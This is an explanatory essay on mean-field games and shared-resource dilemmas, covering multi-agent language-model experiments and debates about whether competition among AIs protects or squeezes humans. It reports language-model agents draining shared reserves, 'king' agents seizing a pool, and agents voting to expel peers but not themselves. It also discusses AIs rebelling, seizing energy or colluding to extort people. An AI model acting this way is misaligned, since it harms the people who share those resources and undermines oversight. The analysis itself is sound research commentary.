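A *mean-field game* models a very large population in which each agent responds to the population's average behaviour but cannot noticeably change that average alone. It suits resources such as computing time, where each extra user makes everyone wait slightly longer but no single user determines whether the supply runs out.

To solve such a game, we guess how the population will behave, find one agent's best response, and check whether the guess would still hold if everyone responded that way. For example, suppose each agent can run its jobs by day or at night. The wait at night is always 4 minutes, and the wait by day is 10 minutes multiplied by the share of agents that choose the day. If we guess that 70 percent will choose the day, the daytime wait is 7 minutes, so every agent does better at night and the guess fails. If we guess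 40 percent, both waits are 4 minutes, so no agent has a reason to switch and the guess is consistent.

*Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Huang, Malhamé and Caines, 2006) and *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) developed this approach by analogy with statistical physics, which describes the average effect of many particles without tracking each one. An agent in such a model needs to know only its own situation and some statistics about the population. This makes it possible to analyse games that would otherwise be too large to solve.

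Real populations are finite, so the method is useful only if its answers are nearly right for them. Huang and colleagues prove that if everyone follows the mean-field strategy, an agent can gain only a little by switching to another. The upper limit on this gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of agents, as long as the mix of kinds of agent stays close to the one the model assumes. The limit for a million agents is a tenth of the limit for 10,000. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) finds the same square-root relationship for the error of the approximation when the number of possible states is finite.

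But the approximation can fail. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) reports both positive and negative results on whether finite games approach the mean-field version. For instance, agents that can recognise and punish one another may sustain a restraint that a model of averages would miss. The standard results also assume that a small change in the population's behaviour has only a small effect on each agent. This is usually true of waiting times, but not of a pool with one server left, where a single agent taking that server leaves none for the others.

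### Why fishers who count for nothing overfish

The *tragedy of the commons*, a term from a 1968 paper by Garrett Hardin, is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each act in their own interest. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, study it in a model of a fishery. The fish stock is 1 when nobody fishes, and it changes at the rate

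0.75 × stock × (1 − stock) − stock × average fishing effort

The first part is natural regrowth and the second is the catch. At the start, the stock is 0.7 and the average effort is 1, so the fish regrow at a rate of 0.16 while the fishers catch them at a rate of 0.70. The stock will collapse unless the fishers cut back.

Fishers pay for their effort and for changing it quickly. They sell their catch at a price that falls as the total catch rises. At the starting values, an extra unit of effort earns a fisher 0.91 and costs 0.60, so fishing more is profitable. But if all the fishers make the same extra effort, the price falls and each earns only 0.42 from it, which is less than it costs. They also leave fewer fish for later. A selfish fisher ignores both effects, because one person's catch barely changes the price or the stock.

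Fish become harder to catch as they become rarer, so selfish fishers don't necessarily empty the sea. In an illustrative calculation with the same numbers, their fishery would eventually settle at a stock of about 0.30, where extra effort earns exactly what it costs. Fishers who maximised their joint profit would keep the stock at about 0.66. The damage therefore depends on costs and prices as well as selfishness, and cheaper boats would make it worse.

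Dayanıklı and Laurière simulated four units of time. They treated a stock below 0.3 as a concern for managers, based on World Wildlife Fund guidance that a healthy stock is around 40 percent of the unfished level and that less than 20 percent is critical. The stock fell below 0.3 when all fishers were selfish, but stayed at around 0.5 when they cooperated fully. Fish that remain at the end have no value in the model, which probably explains part of the difference between 0.5 and the long-run figure of 0.66.

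### Two ways to save some fish

Many real communities avoid the tragedy. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued from field studies that local governance and mutual restraint can prevent it. Dayanıklı and Laurière therefore tried two ways of mixing selfishness with cooperation.

In one version, every fisher is partly altruistic. A fisher with an altruism level of 30 percent plans as though 30 percent of the average effort would change along with their own. In the simulations of this version, the stock fell below 0.3 only when the fishers had no altruism.

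In the other version, some fishers cooperate fully with one another and the rest are selfish. The stock stayed above 0.3 when 30 percent were selfish, but fell below that level when 50 percent or more were. The selfish fishers took advantage of the others' restraint. When they made up 30 percent of the population, they fished more and the cooperators cut back further to protect the stock. For the same overall amount of altruism, spreading it evenly worked better than concentrating it in part of the population.

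This result is encouraging for designers who can give all their agents a little restraint, but discouraging for a single careful company whose competitors' agents have none. However, it comes from one set of parameter values, and the thresholds would change with the costs, the price and the rate of regrowth. The fishers are also perfect optimizers who know how the stock will develop.

The fishers are altruistic only toward one another. Some of their restraint keeps prices high, so the people who buy the fish pay more. Similarly, a group of AI agents could manage a shared resource well for its own purposes and leave little for anyone else.

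### Noisy choices and short plans

*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perfect optimizers with two kinds of weak ones. The first kind estimates the value of each action with a random error and takes the action that looks best. For one common type of error, this produces the exponential formula for noisy choice used throughout the earlier examples. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every agent responds noisily to a population whose choices are also noisy.

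There are several versions of this equilibrium. In one, agents expect to keep making mistakes, like the agent in the earlier ten-choice example that undervalued the right first move. In another, they assume that they will choose perfectly from the next step on. Eich and colleagues show that all the versions approach a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears, and that agents in every version choose all actions equally often as the noise grows without limit. Between these extremes, the versions can lead to different behaviour, as they did in a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors. To predict what a population will do, we therefore need to know both the level of noise and what its members expect of their own future choices.

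The second kind of weak agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again. In a randomly generated game that rewarded agents for avoiding crowds, shorter plans led to equilibria further from the one reached by agents who planned to the end of the game.

Short planning horizons are unlikely to make selfish fishers much more destructive, because even a fisher who looks decades ahead can't save the stock alone. They would make more difference to cooperators, who need to look ahead to see the benefit of leaving fish in the sea. For a single agent, a short horizon removes some of the reasons to acquire resources, but in a large population it can also remove the reasons to conserve them.

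### Take it or leave it

A simple example shows when weak optimization protects a shared resource. Each agent in a very large population can take one unit or leave it. Leaving is worth 0, and taking is worth 1 minus the share of agents who take. If the agents choose noisily, the share settles where

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−rationality × (1 − share)))

The table gives the solution for four levels of rationality and shows what happens to two stocks. One stock survives if up to 60 percent of agents take from it, and the other survives only up to 51 percent.

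| Rationality | Share who take | Value of taking | Average gain per agent | Stock with a limit of 60% | Stock with a limit of 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | survives | survives |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.25 | survives | ruined |
| 5 | 76% | 0.24 | 0.18 | ruined | ruined |
| Perfect optimizers | 100% | 0 | 0 | ruined | ruined |

Perfect optimizers all take because taking is worth something as long as anyone leaves, but when they all take, it is worth nothing. The agents with a rationality of 0.2 come close to the highest possible average gain of 0.25, but only because random choice happens to be nearly ideal in this example.

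Whether the agents' weakness saves the stock depends on the stock's limit. The first stock survives if the rationality parameter is below about 1. The second survives only if it is below about 0.08, where the agents barely respond to the gain. Even agents with no goals would ruin a stock with a limit of 40 percent.

The baseline also depends on how we count the options, as with the ghosts in the Pac-Man example. If there were nine ways to leave the resource alone and one way to take it, only 10 percent of agents choosing at random would take it, and a rationality of 0.2 would raise this to about 12 percent.

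Strong optimizers can also cause damage by overreacting to one another. At a rationality of 10, the equilibrium share is about 84 percent. But if every agent responds to the share it saw in the previous round, the share ends up alternating between about 52 and 99 percent, which would ruin a stock that could survive 90 percent. At a rationality of 5, the swings gradually die out. Eich and colleagues prove more generally that repeated responses of this kind converge if the agents' choices are noisy enough and the game changes smoothly with the population's behaviour.

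The example can also reproduce the pattern in the fishery. If perfect optimizers are all 30 percent altruistic in the sense described above, 77 percent of them take. If 30 percent cooperate fully with one another and the rest are selfish, 85 percent of the population takes. Both shares are lower than in a wholly selfish population but considerably higher than in the population with a rationality of 0.2, so in this example weak optimization protects the resource better than moderate altruism does.

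### Agents that prepare for the worst

So far, the agents have known how the population starts out. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) considers agents that choose noisily and are also cautious about this starting point. In one example, people receive a false report that nobody has a contagious disease. Those who trust it see no reason to stay at home, while cautious people allow for the chance that it is wrong. In the model, cautious agents plan against an imaginary opponent who can make bad starting points more likely but is penalized for straying far from the real probabilities.

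Caution raised the agents' average cost only slightly in the experiments. In an infection game with four possible starting points, cautious agents had an average cost of 22.17, compared with 22.00 for the lowest-cost policy that ignored the risk. In a crowding game, the figures were 3.294 and 3.290. Jeloka and colleagues also found that they could not guarantee convergence without noise in the agents' choices.

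Neither game has a stock that can run out. If there were one, caution could lead agents to take either less or more. An agent that worries about crowding will take less. If every agent at a rationality of 5 planned for a share 10 percentage points above the true one, the share in the take-or-leave example would fall from 76 to about 72 percent. But an agent that worries about finding no servers left tomorrow may take one today, and a population of such agents could cause a shortage.

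### What happens to POWER

In a mean-field game, each agent can treat the rest of the population as part of a fixed environment. Jeloka and colleagues state that once we know how the population will develop, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose rules may change over time. The rules are constant if the population's average behaviour is constant, as in the equilibria studied in *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022).

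This removes one obstacle to applying Turner and colleagues' theorem to a member of a crowd, because the separate random choices of its many neighbours average out. The agent's options still have to match after relabelling, and in a fishery with a shrinking stock they would have to match at each date. If they do, an optimal agent in a crowd will still keep its options open for most goals.

The conclusion applies to one agent in a given crowd, and we can't use it alone to find how much the crowd takes. In the take-or-leave example, a perfect optimizer would take the resource whether 52 or 76 percent of the others did. To find the total, we have to work out how all the agents respond to one another. To know whether that total is harmful, we also need to know how much can be taken without destroying the stock, which doesn't depend on any agent's goals.

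An agent's POWER can fall as the population takes more. With the payoffs fixed as in the example, each agent's POWER under Stavrianos and Turner's multi-agent definition equals the value of taking. This is 0.48 in the population with a rationality of 0.2, 0.24 at a rationality of 5, and 0 among perfect optimizers, who take everything. If we measured only how much each agent could achieve, the perfect optimizers would look the least powerful, even though they ruined both stocks.

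Tests of individual agents could also miss the problem. If a developer removed the tendency to take resources from one agent in a population of a million, the fish stock would hardly change.

### Copies, companies and coalitions

The basic model assumes the agents are interchangeable. Huang and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing several classes of agent, as long as each class has many members. *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications* (2025) goes further and applies the method to a tragedy of the commons in which agents benefit by different amounts from the same harvest. Differences between agents, such as one that books freight and one that writes advertisements, are therefore not a fundamental problem for these models.

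Agents that are copies sharing their random numbers are a more serious problem. At a rationality of 0.2, they would all take at once 52 percent of the time, so even the stock with a limit of 60 percent would have about a one-in-two chance of ruin. Dayanıklı and Laurière leave shared randomness in the stock itself for future work. It would raise a similar difficulty, because a bad year for fish affects every fisher.

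Copies might also reason differently from strangers. A cooperative fisher in the model plans as though everyone else's effort will change along with their own. For a fisher this is a kind of altruism, but for one of a million identical copies with the same instructions, the assumption could be true. A copy that recognised this might leave the resource alone for purely selfish reasons. The standard equilibrium excludes this reasoning because each agent chooses as though everyone else's choices will stay the same.

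The model also assumes that no group of agents acts together, but in practice one company may control a large share of them. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies leaders who each decide for a whole population, where all the populations share one resource. At equilibrium, the resource declines as the number of populations grows, but in some cases it never runs out.

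We can see why by dividing the perfect optimizers in the take-or-leave example into equal blocs, each of which maximises its members' total gain. With one bloc, half the population takes. The share rises to 67 percent with two blocs, 80 percent with four, and 90 percent with nine. A larger bloc has more reason to hold back because more of the crowding it causes falls on its own members.

One perfectly coordinated bloc therefore takes less of the resource than a million independent agents with a rationality of 0.2 do, and would spare even the stock with a limit of 51 percent. But the bloc holds back only because crowding lowers its own gain. If it wanted to deprive someone else of the resource, it could have all its members take at once, which no agent in the uncoordinated population could arrange.

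## Language models competing for limited capacity

The fishery models assume a rule for how agents choose. In 2026, several research groups let language models make some or all of the choices, in populations of 2 to 16 agents.

### Seven small models and one resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a bank of charging stations, with room for between one and six of them. The agents know neither the capacity nor how many agents there are. If there is room for everyone who tries, each of them gains a point and each agent that held back loses one. If too many try, the resource overloads and the scores are reversed.

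Each agent contains a small, old language model, such as GPT-2. The model receives the number of agents that tried in each recent round and predicts the next number. A program outside the model turns this prediction into a probability that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition between 0 and 1. An agent at 1 tries with that probability, while an agent at 0 tries with one minus that probability, so an 80 percent chance of room makes it try 20 percent of the time.

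Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | How agents decide | Learning | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin tosses | No | No |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different models | No | No |
| 4 | Different models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes |

Learning changes an agent's disposition but not its language model. At level 5, agents also join others with similar dispositions and leave groups that do badly. Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the others, running 500 rounds for each of 20 random seeds at every capacity.

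The results depended mainly on the capacity-to-population ratio, which is the number of places divided by the number of agents. Below about 0.5, the coin-tossers overloaded the resource least often. Above about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it. The crossover came at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

However, the coin-tossers have an advantage because Johnson set each coin to the capacity-to-population ratio. With room for two of the seven agents, for example, each agent tries two times in seven, so average demand always equals capacity. By the binomial formula, they overload the resource in 26 percent of rounds when there is room for one, and in 32 to 36 percent at every larger capacity. At level 5, about three or four agents try even when there is room for more. This overloads a resource with two places but not one with five, which may explain much of the crossover.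 The result is therefore clearer evidence that matching demand to capacity helps than that intelligence does harm.

### Groups, swings and winners

Johnson attributes the effect of grouping to the groups' sizes. Agents at level 5 usually split into two groups of three with opposite dispositions, with one agent left over. If the members of each group act together and the groups act independently, the variance of total demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes, 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. The sum would be 49 if all seven agents acted together and 7 if they all acted independently.

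Grouping helps when places are scarce because it prevents a larger herd from forming. When places are plentiful, grouping makes overloads slightly more common, because ungrouped agents spread their demand more evenly.

The paper reports that grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 points, but it gives two different settings for this result. The setting is seven agents with room for two in the text, but 15 agents at a ratio of 0.40, which means room for six, in the caption of the main figure. Dividing 11.9 by the caption's standard error of 0.9 points gives about 13, close to the test statistic of 13.6 that the text quotes for 15 agents, so the caption is probably right.

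When the resource had room for only one agent, the level-5 population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2 percent of the time. Johnson presents this as some individuals profiting while the system fails, but these agents won mostly by holding back while agents with the opposite disposition went for the resource. An agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back, and only 8.5 percent of rounds were not overloaded, so these agents must have won at least 75.7 percent of rounds without getting the resource.

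Agents earn points for guessing what the crowd will do, but an agent that needs to charge a car gains nothing by correctly predicting that it won't be able to. Nor can agents accumulate anything that helps in later rounds. The experiment is therefore about coordination, and winning it doesn't amount to having power. Johnson also built the learning and grouping into a program around the models, and leaves open whether such agents would form groups by themselves.

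### Do larger models do worse?

Johnson cites an earlier companion study, Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), as evidence that more capable models have the same problem. Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with three or four agents and the same payoffs, but this time they told the agents the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, larger commercial models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent, and agents choosing by coin toss would do so in 31.25 percent.

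This is weak evidence that size makes things worse. The researchers acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness. Personality had a large effect: with three agents and room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the resource 25 percent of the time, while agents told to be optimistic did so 89 percent of the time.

The 72.5 percent figure also conflicts with another result in the paper. When four agents overload a resource with room for two, at least three of them must be trying to use it. The average agent would therefore have contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a cluster that averaged 21 percent. The two figures can't both be right if they come from the same runs.

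Coin-tossing is also a demanding standard, because it isn't the best way to win points. In an illustrative calculation, four perfect optimizers using the same equilibrium strategy would each try to use the resource in about 65 percent of rounds and would overload it in 57 percent. The smaller models overloaded it at close to that rate. The payoff rule could therefore cause many of the overloads, and a population that played this game better could overload the resource more often than one that tossed coins.

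### Crowding one server and leaving another idle

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found the opposite problem in newer models. In their main test, nine agents each have one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B two. A has recovered from a failure, but the official status report still lists it as unavailable. All nine agents see a record of a successful request to A.

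Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then sent all nine jobs to A, leaving B idle. Three of the jobs failed. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. The two servers together could have completed eight.

The same choice overused one server and underused the other. Similar rules can also cause overuse and underuse in turn. In a version without a failure, all 16 copies of Luna went to A, the ten that A rejected all went to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. If there were only one resource, and every agent used it after a quiet round and avoided it after a busy one, the agents would alternate between overloading it and leaving it unused. Strong optimizers behaved in much the same way in the earlier mean-field example.

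The nine agents could not see one another's choices, so they weren't conforming to a majority. They had identical information and therefore chose independently with identical probabilities. The most jobs they can complete this way is 7.4 on average, when each chooses A about 74 percent of the time. When all nine chose A, each could have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty by switching to B alone, so this wasn't an equilibrium. Telling Haiku that nine agents were active made no difference.

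Giving the agents different information did help some models. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent in a group a different random number, without saying what it was for, Sol's average rose from 6 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25. When they gave everyone in a group the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.1. The overall share of requests sent to A was almost the same with shared and different numbers, so the difference in jobs came from variation within each group. Haiku kept choosing A whatever its number.

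Asking agents to predict one another is a less reliable solution, according to *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). If two agents choose independently among eight targets, and both use the same probabilities, they will pick the same one at least one time in eight, however capable they are. The agents in the study correctly predicted a teammate's choice more than 90 percent of the time when both needed the same target, but only about 30 percent of the time when they needed different ones. Telling agents how to use labels such as "Leader" and "Follower" to divide the work raised their success at dividing targets from 73 to 99 percent.

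These results, too, are about coordination. Each agent seeks a server for only one job, and getting it gives the agent no advantage over the others.

### Recent results from simulated commons

When a resource has to last, what agents take now affects what they can do later. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, the best-known test of how language models manage such a resource. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which agents play fishers who, for up to 12 simulated months, alternate between choosing a catch and talking to one another. Few of the models originally tested could sustain the fish stock.

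*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a version with five agents, each of which needs seven fish a round. The lake can supply 50 fish a round when they are ample, but only 28 in the harshest setting, too few for all five agents. In some runs the agents could also propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. The table shows how often the fishery lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent still active, in five runs per model and setting.

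| Model | Ample fish, no laws | Ample fish, laws | Too few fish, no laws | Too few fish, laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
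| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Average | 72.5% | 85% | 20% | 25% |

With so few runs, differences between individual models are uncertain, but the effect of scarcity is clear. GPT-5.4 Mini never lost the fishery when fish were ample and always lost it when there were too few. Agents can also do badly even when the fishery survives. Mistral Large 3 always kept it going with ample fish and no laws, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents lasted to the end.

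Agents that can't talk may do worse. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without communication, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The resource lasted an average of 27 percent of the 12 rounds with ordinary reasoning, and 85 percent when the agents followed the instructions for dividing work. These percentages measure duration, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the table.

### Taking energy to stay in operation

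In most of these games, researchers tell agents to value the resource itself or the points it brings. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an instrumental goal by telling four copies of a model to keep their own electricity service running for as long as possible. The agents could draw on a shared reserve that refilled itself, fastest when it was half full. They couldn't communicate. Their instructions didn't tell them to preserve the reserve, but did warn that heavy use could reduce its future capacity.

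Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When the reserve could replace at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at a healthy level. When it could replace only 9.2 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The agents were supposed to protect the service, but emptying the reserve led to a shortfall in supply, over 90 percent of which came in the second half of the runs.

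Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish agents with simple fixed policies would preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.90 would run it down much as the language models did. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models.

This population therefore seems to have been more destructive because its agents were weak optimizers that cared too little about later rounds. Each of the four agents could noticeably affect its own future supply by holding back, whereas a selfish fisher among millions gains almost nothing from restraint. However, agents could request only what they still needed that night, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would take more than they needed from the reserve.

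### When one agent has more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines control over other agents. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. When the agents were equal, GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and several other models preserved the pool for 12 rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. Borah then made one agent a "king", which acts last and can take everything that remains.

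GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100 percent to zero. GPT-4o still preserved the pool every time, but a GPT-4o-mini king took an average of 96 percent of what was left, and the pool lasted only one round. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 73 percent. It fell by 35 percent with a "boss", who also acts last but can take no more than anyone else, so both acting last and the king's right to take more seem to matter.

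This shows how much damage one agent can do once it has power over a resource. But the kings didn't have to seek that power, and many used it in ways that lowered even their own earnings. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If the others take nothing, a king who takes all $120 earns $40 once, while a king who takes nothing earns $30 every round. In a separate test, six of the models preferred sustainable use to immediate maximum extraction at least 92 percent of the time, so they could recognise the better strategy even though they didn't reliably follow it.

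Rehm's agents could gain control over one another by passing laws that expelled members. When the preview named the agents who would be expelled, such laws made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed. In seven of the eight models, agents supported expulsion laws they had proposed more often when the preview named a peer than when it named them. For Qwen 3.5 122B, support was 85 percent when the preview named a peer and 3 percent when it named the proposer.

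A single sentence could reverse this apparent self-preservation. In a controlled vote with too few fish for everyone, agents accepted their own expulsion 34 percent of the time. The figure rose to 91 percent when Rehm added a note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5 percent with a note about self-interest. The self-interest note also made agents more willing to expel others. Changing the instructions shared by a population of copies could therefore switch them all from self-sacrificing to self-protective at once, without any change to the underlying model.

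## Whether competition among AIs protects or squeezes humans

In the simulated commons, language models competed only with one another, but in the wider economy people need many of the same resources as AIs. Writers disagree about whether competition among AIs would help or harm people. Rival AIs might bid for what people can offer and limit one another's power, but they might also bid up the prices of things people need.

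### The case for protection

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks people could still have well-paid work. The argument rests on *comparative advantage*, which a worker has in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would. Suppose that a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour and has no more valuable work to do. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up its more valuable engineering work, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human. This works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks computing power could be that limit, because human brains and muscles don't use any.

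Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, considers a future in which people have few skills left to sell, and compares their position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants low prices and secure property, and has much less reason to care what the neighbours value. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on "retirement income" among far more capable AIs if the AIs kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves. An AI that helped to overturn people's property rights would then presumably also weaken its own.

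A commenter on the post replied that such laws must also prevent any one agent from gaining too much power. The commenter thought this might be possible if many AIs competed with one another, because societies had learned to restrain powerful people through competition. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects instead that AIs that wanted us to get what we want would in principle be far better for us than ones that merely traded with us. Hanson's argument is most useful if we can't count on getting such AIs.

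Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under today's law, an AI's owner can delete it or take whatever it earns. An AI with goals of its own therefore has little to lose by rebelling, and people who expect a rebellion have reason to strike first. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does.

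Legal rights would allow small trades, each worth 3 to each side. The two sides can repeat these trades unless a war ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

The argument depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. But with a discount factor of 0.999 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so attacking is still better. Trading is better only if the factor is above 0.9994. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000 to each side in total, a side should choose it only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same.

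Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights and argues that in the long run, as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less to gain by it. Barnett compares them to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today but might if they controlled the world's major governments.

A critic could answer that people would be more like wild animals, which we harm as a side effect of clearing forests. Barnett doubts this for three reasons. People can negotiate agreements, and they may be able to enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt norms that protect less capable agents, because each AI could expect newer ones to overtake it.

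### The case for a squeeze

Smith sees a danger that people could lose what they need to live, as wild animals lose their habitat, without anyone wishing them harm. If companies can turn more energy into more computing power, then energy limits both AI and people, and comparative advantage may no longer protect human workers. It could become profitable to starve people to run more AI. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers fell sharply after motor vehicles arrived because the urban land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses.

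Smith expects that most governments would prevent people from starving, and that the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI more than energy does. In 2026, Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, writing that the real economic danger is that AI will use up the land and energy people need, and calling for some legal limits on data centres.

Salib and Goldstein make a similar concession. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do the work itself if that took less energy than a person uses. It would also have a strong incentive to seize the energy supply.

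Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage even where it holds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues in a 2025 paper, cited in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work.

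In Smith's example, one unit of computing does as much doctoring as five hours of human work. If computing became so plentiful that a unit cost $50, a human doctor could charge no more than $10 an hour. Smith thinks the price of computing need not fall this far, because a society made rich by AI would keep finding more valuable uses for it. How well the doctor could live on $10 an hour would also depend on other prices. AI might make medical advice almost free, but land would still be scarce.

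So far, wages have held up well under automation. By Smith's figures, the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share of US income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. But in that time machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, so this record is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all tasks.

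People could also become richer and still lose access to scarce resources. Suppose people and AIs bid for 100 plots of land. At first people spend 30 and AIs spend 10, so people get 75 plots. Later people are twice as rich and spend 60, but AIs spend 270. The price of a plot is now more than eight times as high, and people get only 18.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two levels of this problem. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

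They argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without human work and thought. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI profits, for example, has less reason to give its citizens a say. Competition drives the change, because companies that require close human oversight may lose to companies that don't. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that gain from replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

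None of this requires an AI to seek power or coordinate with other AIs, but it does require AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress. The outcome also depends heavily on who owns the AIs. People who own shares in AI companies, or whose governments tax those companies and pass on the money, would have more to spend on land as the AIs earned more, so the squeeze would fall mainly on people who live on wages.

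Steven Byrnes raised a more hostile version in the comments on Barnett's post. He argued that AIs that didn't care about people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. They might offer people a deal to avoid a fight, but it would amount to extortion, and the terms would get worse as people lost bargaining power. Barnett replied that people would probably still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much value.

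### How much competing AIs would offer

Mohseni's model is directly relevant to this disagreement because it compares people's position with the one they had before AI. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the *human share* is the fraction that humans get. *Capability* is how much the AI advances its own goal with each unit of resources it keeps. *Independence* is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would retain without human labour and institutions. *Alignment*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal.

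The welfare of humans is

human payoff = 1 − exp(−human productivity × human share)

Before AI, humans have all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes them five times as productive, they need only a 0.2 share of the resources to be as well off as before. The following numbers illustrate Mohseni's formulas with a human productivity of 5.

An AI with no alignment gives humans resources only to get something in return. If it works with them, its output is capability × (1 − human share). If it works alone and keeps everything, its output is capability × independence. It therefore gains from working with humans only if

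human share < 1 − independence

Capability is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. If several AIs compete to work with humans, they will raise their offers until the winner gains nothing by winning.

| AI's independence | Highest share competing AIs would offer | Human position compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 times as many effective resources |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 times as many |
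| 0.8 | 0.2 | the same |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | half as many |
| 1 | 0 | none |

Competition among AIs can be very valuable to humans while the AIs still need them. Suppose that humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, and that they need a share of only 0.05 to keep working. A single AI with all the bargaining power would leave them a share of about 0.08, whether its independence was 0.5 or 0.9. Competing AIs would offer as much as 0.5 if their independence was 0.5, but only 0.1 if it was 0.9.

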